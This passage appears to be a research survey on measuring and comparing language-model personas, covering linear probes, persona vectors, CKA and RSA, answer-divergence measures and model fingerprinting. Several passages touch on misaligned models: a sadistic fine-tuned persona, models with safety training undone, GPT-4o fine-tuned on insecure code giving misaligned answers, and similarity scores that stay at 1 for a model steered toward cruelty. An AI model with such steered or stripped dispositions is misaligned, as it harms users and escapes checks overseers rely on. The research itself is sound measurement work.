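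The sharing is only partial. Among the six prompted personas, when a probe trained on one persona was used to predict another's preferences, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict. Probes barely transferred in either direction between the default assistant and a sadistic persona fine-tuned into a much larger model, Qwen3.5 122B. Fine-tuning alone may not explain this, because a probe from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did transfer to 11 fine-tuned characters. The model's size or the particular training could matter.

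The weights of the seven probes point in quite different directions, though we might expect similar directions if the probes use similar information. The mean cosine between them is 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees, and the highest is 0.31.

For example, suppose every activation has the form (x, 2, 3), so only the first number changes. A probe with weights (1, 5, 0) gives x + 10, and a probe with weights (1, 0, 5) gives x + 15. The outputs always differ by exactly 5, so the two probes rank all activations identically. But the cosine between their weights is 1/26, or about 0.04, because each probe puts most of its weight on a different one of the two constant numbers.

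Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, test a measure that accounts for this. For two probes u and v, it is

(uᵀ Σ v) / (√(uᵀ Σ u) × √(vᵀ Σ v))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. This is the same as the correlation between the outputs of the two probes. In the example above it is 1, as it should be.

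Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, then tested each probe on the other datasets in its group. The new measure predicted how well a probe would transfer, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. With ordinary cosine similarity, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

This is consistent with the curved-surface distance, where directions with little variation count for more, because that formula compares activations and this one compares weights. If we rescale every direction to have the same variance, we divide the activations by their spread, so we have to multiply the weights by that spread to keep a probe's output the same.

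Persona researchers can't simply adopt this measure, though. It needs labelled examples from the new task, and its R² fell to 0.79 when the reference direction was a difference between two averages, the usual way to build a persona vector. None of these studies applied it to Gilg and colleagues' seven probes, so the probes' low cosines may have another cause.

One possible explanation is redundancy. When Gilg and colleagues removed the assistant probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences on similar tasks almost as well but failed on new topics. Two probes may therefore find different signals that usually occur together. The model doesn't seem to depend on any one of these signals, since deleting the original direction while the model was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged.

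### Do actions and stated reasons move together?

A persona can sound generous without acting generously, so a vector built from how text sounds might not predict what the model does. Games with money can test whether it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B and steered the model with it during six games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

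In this game, at least, the model's explanations changed along with its actions. When steered towards altruism, it used the word "kind" about once per reply, but when steered equally strongly in the opposite direction, it never used "kind" and wrote about "utility" instead.

In the Apology Game, the player has already cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. At the strongest steering, a judge model rated the replies three times as altruistic as before, but the payment rose by only 50%.

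A vector for forgiveness did worse. In a game where the model decides how much money to entrust to someone who has already betrayed it, steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's ratings but lowered the amount sent. The model wrote about rebuilding trust slowly and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Two other games, about punishing a cheat and choosing a partner, showed the same reversal. Higher projections did not mean more money, though a cautious second chance may be one kind of forgiveness.

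The problem probably arises because a judge model selects the answers that go into a persona vector by how strongly they express the trait in words, and no step in building the vector tests what the model does when money is at stake. The results come from one small model, and the same judge helped build the vectors and rated the games, so the extent of the problem in other models is uncertain.

Sun and Zhang also found that steering away from altruism worked poorly, and past a certain strength it increased offers in two games. They suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the opposite of the altruism direction. If so, two personas could have equally low projections on an altruism vector even though one is indifferent and the other is actively selfish.

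### Are activation-based scores steadier than questionnaires?

Many researchers describe a model's character with the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually have the model fill in a questionnaire, but rewording the questions can change the scores. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to get steadier scores from activations.

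Their method has the model answer questions under three kinds of prompt: one that calls for a trait, one that calls for its opposite, and a neutral one. A judge model rates the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The method then finds how far the average neutral activation lies along the line from the low-trait average to the high-trait average, and reads off the corresponding score:

score = low rating + position × (high rating − low rating)

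If the ratings are 10 and 90 and the neutral activation is 60% of the way along, the score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

Ma and colleagues repeated each method with ten sets of prompts. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, a 120-item questionnaire gave a score of 66.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. A judge's ratings of the model's free answers gave 58.8 with a standard deviation of 15.3, and the activation method gave 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The activation method had the smallest standard deviation for every trait, but sometimes only slightly. For agreeableness in the same model, it was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for judged answers.

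The scores are steadier, but they could still be wrong. The methods put Qwen's extraversion anywhere from 43 to 67, and we can't tell from these figures which score is right. In Llama 3 8B, the activation method gave a neuroticism score of 32, while judges who read the model's free answers gave 12. Ma and colleagues say their main claim is about reducing variation, not about getting the absolute level right.

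The method also assumes that neutral behaviour lies somewhere on the line between a trait and its opposite, which is doubtful if altruism and selfishness have separate directions. A steady score makes it easier to notice that two personas differ, because less of the gap between their scores will be noise from the wording. To learn whether the gap matters, someone would still have to compare it with how the personas behave, which Ma and colleagues did not do.

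## Can representational similarity measures compare personas across models?

Because separately trained models don't share coordinates, representational similarity measures compare how each model arranges the same items. For example, we can give two models the same 200 prompts and check whether prompts that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 neuroscience review, explains that we can likewise compare brains by their tables of distances, without matching the neurons of one brain to those of another.

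### How CKA and RSA work

Let X be a table of one model's activations at some layer, with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. Let Y be the same kind of table for the other model. The rows must be in the same order, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing such tables by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The linear version subtracts each column's average from that column, then computes

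K = X Xᵀ and L = Y Yᵀ

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first model's representations of prompts i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second model. CKA is therefore the cosine between these two tables of dot products.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, usually works with distances. It measures how far apart each pair of prompts is in each model, then correlates the two lists:

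RSA = correlation of |xᵢ − xⱼ| with |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs of prompts

Here is an example with three prompts, where model A has two activations per prompt and model B has one.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (2, 4) | 8 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The rows of K are (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The rows of L are (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 36, and the squared entries add up to 40 and 36, so

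CKA = 36 / √(40 × 36) ≈ 0.95

For RSA, the distances are 2, 3.16 and 3.16 in model A and 0, 3 and 3 in model B, so their correlation is exactly 1. Both scores are high because both models separate prompt 3 from the others, even though model B doesn't distinguish prompts 1 and 2.

Neither score changes if we rotate a model's activations, reorder their columns, multiply them all by the same positive number or add the same vector to every row. Both can change if we stretch the activations along only one direction. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should be sensitive to this kind of stretching. They prove that if a measure ignores every invertible linear change, it can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are prompts, as is usual with language models.

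*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that RSA's behaviour depends on how we compare two prompts within a model. For example, if we use cosine similarity on uncentred activations, adding the same vector to every prompt's activations would change the result.

### Why a table of prompts can miss a persona

Suppose a persona adds the same vector v to the activation for every prompt, so that yᵢ = xᵢ + v. If the average activation was m, it is now m + v. Centring gives

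yᵢ − (m + v) = xᵢ + v − m − v = xᵢ − m

The two centred tables are identical, so linear CKA at that layer is exactly 1, however long v is. The distances don't change either, because (xᵢ + v) − (xⱼ + v) = xᵢ − xⱼ. RSA on Euclidean distances is therefore also 1.

This is a serious problem for comparing personas, because steering adds a constant vector to a model's activations, and fine-tuning can have a similar effect. We could steer a model until it answered every question cruelly, and it would still score 1 against the original at the layer where we added the vector. The score might fall in later layers, where the vector can affect different prompts differently.

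*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) may have run into this problem. Usama and Chang gave 17 models 100 queries under 20 system prompts, and used linear CKA to compare the activations of each query's tokens with and without the system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50% of layers on average, while safety prompts changed 7%, about as many as near-empty prompts did. Prompts that imposed restrictions and prompts that lifted them had almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts but don't act on them deeply.

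Another possibility is that a safety prompt adds roughly the same vector to every token, which CKA couldn't detect. That would explain why a linear probe could identify the category of prompt at every layer. It would also explain the matching profiles. Each profile compares a prompt with no prompt, so two prompts could push activations in opposite directions and get the same scores.

Usama and Chang found that models with more changed layers also changed their wording more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76. But they compared whole models by how much their wording overlapped, so the result is weak evidence about whether any two personas share dispositions.

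### Comparing tables of personas

The remedy is to make the personas the items. In each model, we average a persona's activations over a fixed set of questions, which gives one point per persona, and then measure the distance between every pair:

D(p, q) = |aₚ − a_q|

where aₚ is the average for persona p. If each persona simply adds its own vector to the model's usual activations, this distance is |vₚ − v_q|, so the table contains exactly what a table of prompts leaves out. We can then correlate the two models' tables. If the three rows in the earlier example were a reviewer, a consultant and a ghost, we would learn that both models set the ghost apart but only model A distinguishes the reviewer from the consultant. The role-by-role correlations that Lu and colleagues calculated are a version of this with one axis at a time.

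We can compare a single persona across two models by correlating its row in one model's table with its row in the other's. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this for traits, using one table derived from people and one from a model's activations. Each of the 385 rows represents a pair of traits. The median correlation between matching rows is 0.8, although a few are negative. The correlation between the whole tables is 0.71 even after excluding comparisons within clusters of connected traits, which might have inflated it.

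A table of personas still misses any difference between the models that all the personas share. If every character in one model is crueller than its counterpart in the other by the same amount and in the same direction, the tables will be identical. Someone would have to look at the models' behaviour to notice the difference.

Small numbers of items also cause trouble for CKA. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 items and 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA of 0.976. We can work out why. With n items and d dimensions, each entry on the diagonal of K or L is about d, because it is an item's dot product with itself. The other entries are only about √d in size and have random signs, so they mostly cancel when we multiply the two tables together. This leaves

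CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n) = 8,192 / 8,392 ≈ 0.976

Debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal to zero and applies a further correction, reduced the score to 0.001. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than random numbers do, so the bias is usually smaller. But a study of personas will often have only a few hundred items, so it should use either debiased CKA or RSA, which also leaves out the diagonal.

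### How a persona rearranges concepts

Averaging reduces each persona to a single point, which loses any effect that varies between prompts. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that such effects can be large. They prompted eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, by subtracting the activations for words at one end from those for words at the other. The subtraction would cancel any vector added equally to every word, but the axes still changed with the persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the "liberal" end of the liberal–conservative axis had a cosine of 0.39 with "good" under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one.

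Kozlowski and colleagues made a table of cosines between axes for each persona and subtracted the conservative table from the liberal one. They compared these differences between models because most of the space stays the same under both personas. "Lawyer" remains close to "attorney", for example, so comparing the full tables would mostly measure what the personas have in common. The difference tables had an average correlation of 0.84 between models three-quarters of the way through the network, so the change from one persona to the other is much the same in all eight models.

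They also checked the tables against behaviour by steering Llama along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measuring how its ratings of words shifted on another, such as good–bad. The difference between the two personas' tables predicted the difference between these shifts, with a correlation of 0.69. This is better evidence than a high similarity score because it concerns how the model responds to an intervention. However, the responses were one-word ratings, which are very different from what a persona would do in an emergency.

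### Why do different models agree?

Two models may arrange personas in the same way because they learned from similar text. Almost any model trained on English will have learned that pirates are more like smugglers than like accountants. Kozlowski and colleagues found that their difference tables correlated at 0.64 with a table built from much simpler word models trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and emails. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that five small models arrange emotions almost identically, but leaves open whether this comes from the English language itself or from how the models are built and trained.

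Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how much of a model's internal arrangement is shared with other models, and how much of it shows in the model's own answers. They tested eight models on 5,000 common nouns. In a forced-choice task, each model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In a free-association task, it gave five words it associated with a noun. Schiekiera and colleagues counted two nouns as similar if they led to similar responses, then used RSA to compare these similarities with those between the nouns' activations.

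| Compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' activations | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a simple word model | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |

Other models' activations predicted a model's internal arrangement much better than its own answers did, though the answers added a little information. On nouns held out from fitting, a regression that used the other models and two simple word models had an R² of 0.569, and adding both kinds of answer raised it to 0.587.

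For personas, this means that a correlation of 0.7 between two models' tables may not be unusually high. We would need to know whether it is higher than the correlation between either model and a typical third one. The results also suggest that question format matters when we can't see a model's activations. Forced choice probably did better because it compared every noun with every other, while free associations were scattered over a huge vocabulary and rarely overlapped. A researcher could adapt the forced-choice task to personas by asking which two of 16 characters are most like a given one.

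### Do similar models cooperate better?

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested whether CKA predicts how well two models work together. They measured CKA between 23 open models on four sets of text, including Wikipedia articles and maths problems. For each pair, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaged the scores, so a model scores below 1 even against itself. They then had all 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with itself, play eight games.

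Four games measured cooperation. In the first, one player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word. In the second, the players contribute to a shared pot that grows by 30% before they split it. In the third, each player claims part of a dollar, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than a dollar. In the fourth, each player picks a number and tries to match two-thirds of the average of the two numbers. In the other four games, the players brainstorm together and then each write something, such as a haiku.

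Some models are better players than others, so Potter and colleagues fitted

outcome = α + β × CKA + effect of model i + effect of model j + error

where β is the effect of similarity. Using CKA on Wikipedia text, the fitted increase from a CKA of 0 to a CKA of 1 was 88% for correct guesses, 35% for money in the shared-pot game, 30% for money in the dollar game and 4.5% for scores in the number game. No real pair covers that whole range. Between the lowest and highest scores observed, correct guesses rose by about 66%.

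Similar models were also less original. Potter and colleagues counted how many of ten outputs were really distinct, and for haiku this number fell by 3.4 per unit of CKA. Writing quality showed no clear trend. CKA still predicted both cooperation and originality after the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

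In these games, acting alike doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Each dollar in the shared pot returns 65 cents to each player, so two completely selfish models would behave identically and earn nothing. When Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two players' choices, CKA still predicted the outcome in the shared-pot and dollar games. CKA therefore seems to capture something other than a tendency to make the same choices, and its link to good outcomes doesn't establish that models get along because they have similar characters.

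The similarity may reflect a shared understanding of words. Its link with cooperation and originality was strongest in the first third of the layers, and Potter and colleagues suggest that the models share basic vocabulary and meaning. If shared character were responsible, we would expect a stronger link in later layers, because steering works best in central layers and Kozlowski and colleagues found that persona-consistent representations form only in the second half of the network. The effect was also largest in the word-guessing game, where vocabulary matters most. Shared understanding could help in the money games too, because the players read each other's reasoning after every round.

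### Fingerprints that recognise a model's relatives

Representational similarity has had more success at identifying which model another one came from. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of this kind, called fingerprints, which are used mainly to protect ownership and trace a model's origin.

An early example is REEF, a method based on CKA. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 200 questions through Llama 2 7B and other models. Models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.96 against it on average, and unrelated ones scored 0.24. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on a further 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.996.

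This robustness is useful for catching stolen models but is a drawback for comparing personas. Vicuna, a chat assistant made from Llama 2, scored 0.9985 against the base model, although post-training had given it an assistant character that the base model lacked. REEF is designed to detect lineage even when a model has changed a great deal, so a high score does not show that two models have similar characters.

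REEF was less accurate in later tests. Tang and colleagues applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models. With debiased CKA, related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65, and the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B was closer to the base version of Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). In a separate comparison, the average similarity among the seven models was 0.69. It was still 0.46 after Tang and colleagues replaced all the models' weights with random numbers, so models that have learned nothing can score that high.

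*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested REEF on the harder task of finding a model's direct parent among up to 19 candidates, some of them close relatives. REEF ranked the correct parent first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. A method that uses only answer probabilities identified the parent in all 22.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) built a fingerprint from a disposition, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the difference to length 1. They averaged the results over the middle layers to get a refusal vector for each model, and compared models by the cosine between these vectors. The method matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six.

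Cosines between independently trained models were close to zero, as we would expect from vectors in unrelated coordinates. This doesn't mean that the models differ in their disposition to refuse harmful requests, since safety-trained models generally do refuse them. Within a family, models whose safety training had been undone still had a cosine of about 0.5 with the original, though their refusals had been weakened or removed. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with many of its weights deleted, had cosines of only 0.29 to 0.34 with its relatives. Neither a low cosine nor a moderately high one is therefore enough to tell whether a model still refuses.

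## How are personas compared by the distribution of their answers?

Researchers can compare two personas by asking both the questions in a probe set, recording how often each persona gives each possible answer, and measuring how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. Similarly, if a refusal vector doesn't show whether a model still refuses, they can send the model harmful requests and count its refusals.

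### Two measures of divergence

Suppose a question has a fixed list of possible answers. Persona P gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and persona Q gives it with probability qᵢ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is how many times more likely P is to give answer i than Q is, and the divergence is the average log of this ratio over P's answers. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

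For example, suppose we ask two personas whether they would tell a friend that his novel is dull. P says yes half the time, so its distribution is (0.5, 0.5). Q says yes nine times out of ten, so its distribution is (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(P, Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(Q, P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

The result depends on which persona comes first, which is awkward for a measure of likeness. It is also infinite if P sometimes gives an answer that Q never gives. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares a substitute set of counselling conversations with real ones, reports that this happens routinely with small amounts of text.

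The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each persona with M, the average of the two distributions:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

In the example, M is (0.7, 0.3), so

JS(P, Q) ≈ ½ × 0.087 + ½ × 0.116 ≈ 0.10 nats

The largest possible value is ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), which occurs when the personas have no answers in common. In bits, the maximum is 1 and the example comes to 0.15. Researchers use both units, so it's worth checking which one a paper uses.

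*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) uses both Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two personas' probabilities for each answer. In the example, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This is the difference between the personas' chances of saying yes, so it is easier to picture than a divergence of 0.10 nats.

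### One question in a hundred

To get a single score for two personas, researchers usually average the divergence over the whole probe set. Suppose two personas give identical answers to 99 questions and always give opposite answers to the remaining one. Their average divergence is

(99 × 0 + 1 × 0.693) / 100 ≈ 0.007 nats

Two personas that disagree on only one of a hundred questions could get the same score as two that differ slightly on all of them, with one saying yes 50% of the time and the other 62%. We might never notice the second pair's difference in conversation. But if the first pair disagrees about whether to help a user poison a neighbour, that disagreement matters more than the other 99 answers together.

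The score also depends on the choice of questions. If 50 of the 100 questions were rewordings of the one about poison, the average divergence of the first pair would be 0.35 nats, half of the maximum, although neither persona had changed. A low average is therefore evidence of likeness only in the kinds of situation that the probe set covers, and in proportion to how many questions it has about each. Reporting the largest divergences alongside the average would make the question about poison stand out. A researcher could also give more weight to questions with higher stakes, but would have to judge how high the stakes of each question are.

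### Sampling noise

When a researcher estimates the probabilities by repeated sampling, two batches of answers from the same persona will rarely match exactly. Because the divergence can't be negative, these chance differences raise the average score across questions rather than cancelling out.

We can estimate by how much. For small differences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to ⅛ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. If both batches contain n answers from one persona with k possible answers, the expected value of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is 2mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/n. Adding up the terms gives

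expected divergence from noise ≈ (k − 1) / (4n) nats

This approximation works when none of the answers is very rare. For an evenly split yes-or-no question asked 15 times per batch, it gives a noise level of 1/60, or about 0.017 nats. That is more than twice the 0.007 nats that separated the two personas who disagreed about poison. With 150 answers per batch, the noise falls to 0.0017 nats.

A divergence between two personas needs a baseline. *GEMCo* obtains one by splitting the real conversations in half and measuring the divergence between the halves. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* describes another option, the bootstrap, which involves drawing new batches at random from the answers already collected, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the result varies.

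### Scoring free text

Many dispositions show up only in longer answers, where counting identical answers doesn't work because two long replies almost never match word for word. One alternative is to compare only the start of each reply. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's first-token probabilities under a prompt that mentions an identity and under a neutral prompt. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens from vocabularies of at least 33,000 accounted for more than 90% of the divergence. These tokens were the beginnings of words associated with the identity, so the measure detected content rather than filler. It would still miss the difference between two personas that both begin with "I think" and then disagree.

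Researchers can also sort replies into categories and compare how often each category occurs. *GEMCo* does this with counsellors' strategies and clients' emotions, using between 7 and 66 categories. A researcher could similarly label a persona's replies as complying, refusing or stalling. The comparison depends on the list of categories, since two kinds of refusal with the same label count as identical.

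Text embeddings can be used to compare replies without a list. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each reply into a vector, and replies with similar content tend to have vectors with high cosine similarity. The vectors also reflect tone and format, which can be a problem, as discussed below.

Finally, a researcher can have a language model judge the replies against written criteria. The judge can be told, for example, to consider only honesty and ignore style. However, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, decided against using a model judge because its verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded, vary from run to run, and each require a call to a powerful model.

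### Recognising a model from one-word answers

The most thorough use of answer distributions so far has been to identify models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) wanted to let customers check whether a company selling access to a model is really running that model. Bruckner wrote ten trivial requests, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or a city, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. These 40 prompts were put to 165 models, usually 30 times each with ordinary random sampling. The whole study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

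The method works because language models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models tend towards different answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. On a typical prompt, a model's most common answer made up 71% of its answers.

Bruckner defined the distance between two models as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, in bits, averaged over the prompts. The median distance between different models was 0.463. When Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.140. That is almost as large as the 0.15 bits between the two personas with different views on telling a friend the truth, so without this comparison we might mistake noise for a real difference.

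To check a seller's claim, a customer would measure the distance between the seller's model and a trusted copy, and accept the claim if the distance is below some threshold. With a higher threshold, the customer rejects fewer honest sellers but accepts more impostors. The error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent is called the equal error rate, and in this study it was 7.3%. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 comparisons between a model and itself fail, and about 2,000 of the 27,060 comparisons between different models pass. The equal error rate is 23.3% with one prompt and 10.6% with eight.

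An error rate of 7.3% may be good enough for checking one claim, but it is much less useful for a search. Comparing an unknown model with all 165 could be expected to give about 12 false matches alongside the true one.

The distances also reflect lineage. In 59.5% of cases, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a finding about the answers served, not about anyone's intent. But heavy post-training can erase the family resemblance. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models comes from Llama 3.3 but was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

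The measured distance also depends on which provider runs the model. When two providers served the same model, the median distance between their versions was 0.227, and 10 of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Possible reasons include updated weights and compression to cut costs. Comparing two personas through different providers may therefore also measure differences between the providers.

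### Recognising a system prompt

Bruckner used one fixed system prompt, which asked for one-word answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model changes character. Chen and colleagues wanted the owner of a system prompt to be able to tell from a rival product's answers alone whether the rival had copied the prompt. Their prompts assign tasks, such as medical diagnosis, rather than characters. But a system prompt is the usual way to create a persona, so their work is the closest to a test of persona fingerprints.

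For each of eight benchmarks, they wrote an original prompt, a clone that gave the same instructions in different words, and an unrelated prompt for another task in the same field. They tested every pairing of four models, with one running the original and the other the suspect, on 250 questions per benchmark. With three answers per question and prompt, this came to 288,000 responses. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of the three answers and computed

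gap = cos(original, suspect) − cos(original, unrelated)

The second term is subtracted because any two answers to the same factual question will be similar, whatever the prompt. A positive gap after the subtraction suggests a copy.

On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in how similar the answers were. The figure was 42.9% for maths word problems, where prompts can lead to different styles of working. It was only 1.7% for MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, because most of the questions have one right answer that any prompt will produce, so two very different personas could look identical on a probe set like this.

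When the original and the suspect ran on the same model, the gap distinguished clones from unrelated prompts with an AUC of 0.876. When they ran on different models, the average AUC was 0.725. The method sometimes failed badly on short answers. In a task that involved classifying text as positive or negative, a fingerprint taken from Claude and tested on GPT had an AUC of 0.239, so the clone usually looked less like the original than the unrelated prompt did.

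Chen and colleagues also tried to make their own method fail. Completely rewriting a prompt while keeping its function had little effect, and the AUC stayed at 0.889 or above on all six benchmarks tested. But on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing. On MMLU, the same sentence only moved the AUC from 0.855 to 0.863. Tone evidently makes up much of the embedding when an answer is only a few words long.

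Comparing personas by embeddings of short answers can be misleading. If a persona becomes more formal, its score could change completely, even if it is no less honest and no more willing to cause harm.

Chen and colleagues simulated the imperfect copies of a prompt that a thief might extract. On MMLU, the noisiest copies were easier to recognise than a careful paraphrase (AUC 0.982 against 0.886). They suspect that extracted text keeps more of the original's phrasing, whereas a human paraphraser adds their own style. If so, the measure partly reflects shared wording, and two prompts that describe the same character in different words would look less alike than they should.

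### Lineage and character

In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that a behavioural fingerprint has to withstand disturbances such as random sampling, refusal policies and differences in system prompts. Such a fingerprint should stay the same when the persona changes, so it has the same drawback as REEF for comparing personas.

To build a fingerprint of a source model, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They keep those where the model prefers the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and where an unrelated model rarely chooses that option. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint.

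They illustrate the effect with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the base model 32 times, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched it 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, which is the rate expected from guessing among four options. The two separately trained models can therefore agree on about half of their answers or only a quarter, depending on how the questions were chosen.

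Zhang and colleagues then tested the fingerprint on models with various system prompts and settings. One prompt told the model it was a teacher, and another told it to imitate Stephen Hawking's personality and speaking style. The AUC over all the variants was 0.995. A sixth of the related pairs involved role-play, so the AUC couldn't have been that high if the method had failed on those pairs. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which generates new questions from a model's earlier responses, also reports good results under diverse system prompts.

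The perturbation-response method from Zeng and colleagues, which found the direct parent of all 22 models in the comparison with REEF, relies on even stranger quirks. It makes 13 small edits to each multiple-choice question, such as adding a space, inserting "Please answer carefully" or replacing "choose" with "select". For each edit and each option, it records

response = log(probability after the edit / probability before)

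A model's response is the change in the log probability of an option, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 gives a response of log 1.25, or 0.22. The method takes the 25 questions, out of 971, on which both models react most strongly, and computes the cosine between their responses. Counting how often two models chose the same option found the parent in only 14 of 22 cases. The direction of these small shifts clearly helps show where a model came from, but it would be odd to call a reaction to an extra space part of a model's character.

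Style can also persist when models play a role. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, gave models from several companies the same instructions for analysing political statements, then trained a small classifier to recognise which model had written each analysis. On 24 new statements, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.978, where 1 means no misses or false attributions. Some of the clues are stock phrases, such as GPT-5.2's "not verifiable as stated". We can't infer from this score whether the models reached different verdicts.

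*PersonalBench* (2026) reports a similar result for imitation. When Qwen imitated different authors, its texts had an average stylistic similarity of 0.918 to one another, compared with 0.753 to texts by another model, GLM, and less than 0.5 to the real authors' work.

Models with a common ancestor share much of their training, so lineage is probably a reasonable first guide to character. But it fails in the cases where we most need an answer. Betley and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. A fingerprint that worked as intended would match the fine-tuned model to the original because they share a lineage, although only the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers.

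Arbitrary preferences are useful for identifying a model because training leaves them to vary from model to model. Developers have little reason to care whether their model prefers 42 or 47, but most of them train it not to lie to customers. The question "Would you lie to a customer?" will therefore do little to tell one assistant from another, but it is a better question about character than any request for a random number. Researchers comparing characters should choose questions whose answers matter and expect many pairs of models to agree on them.

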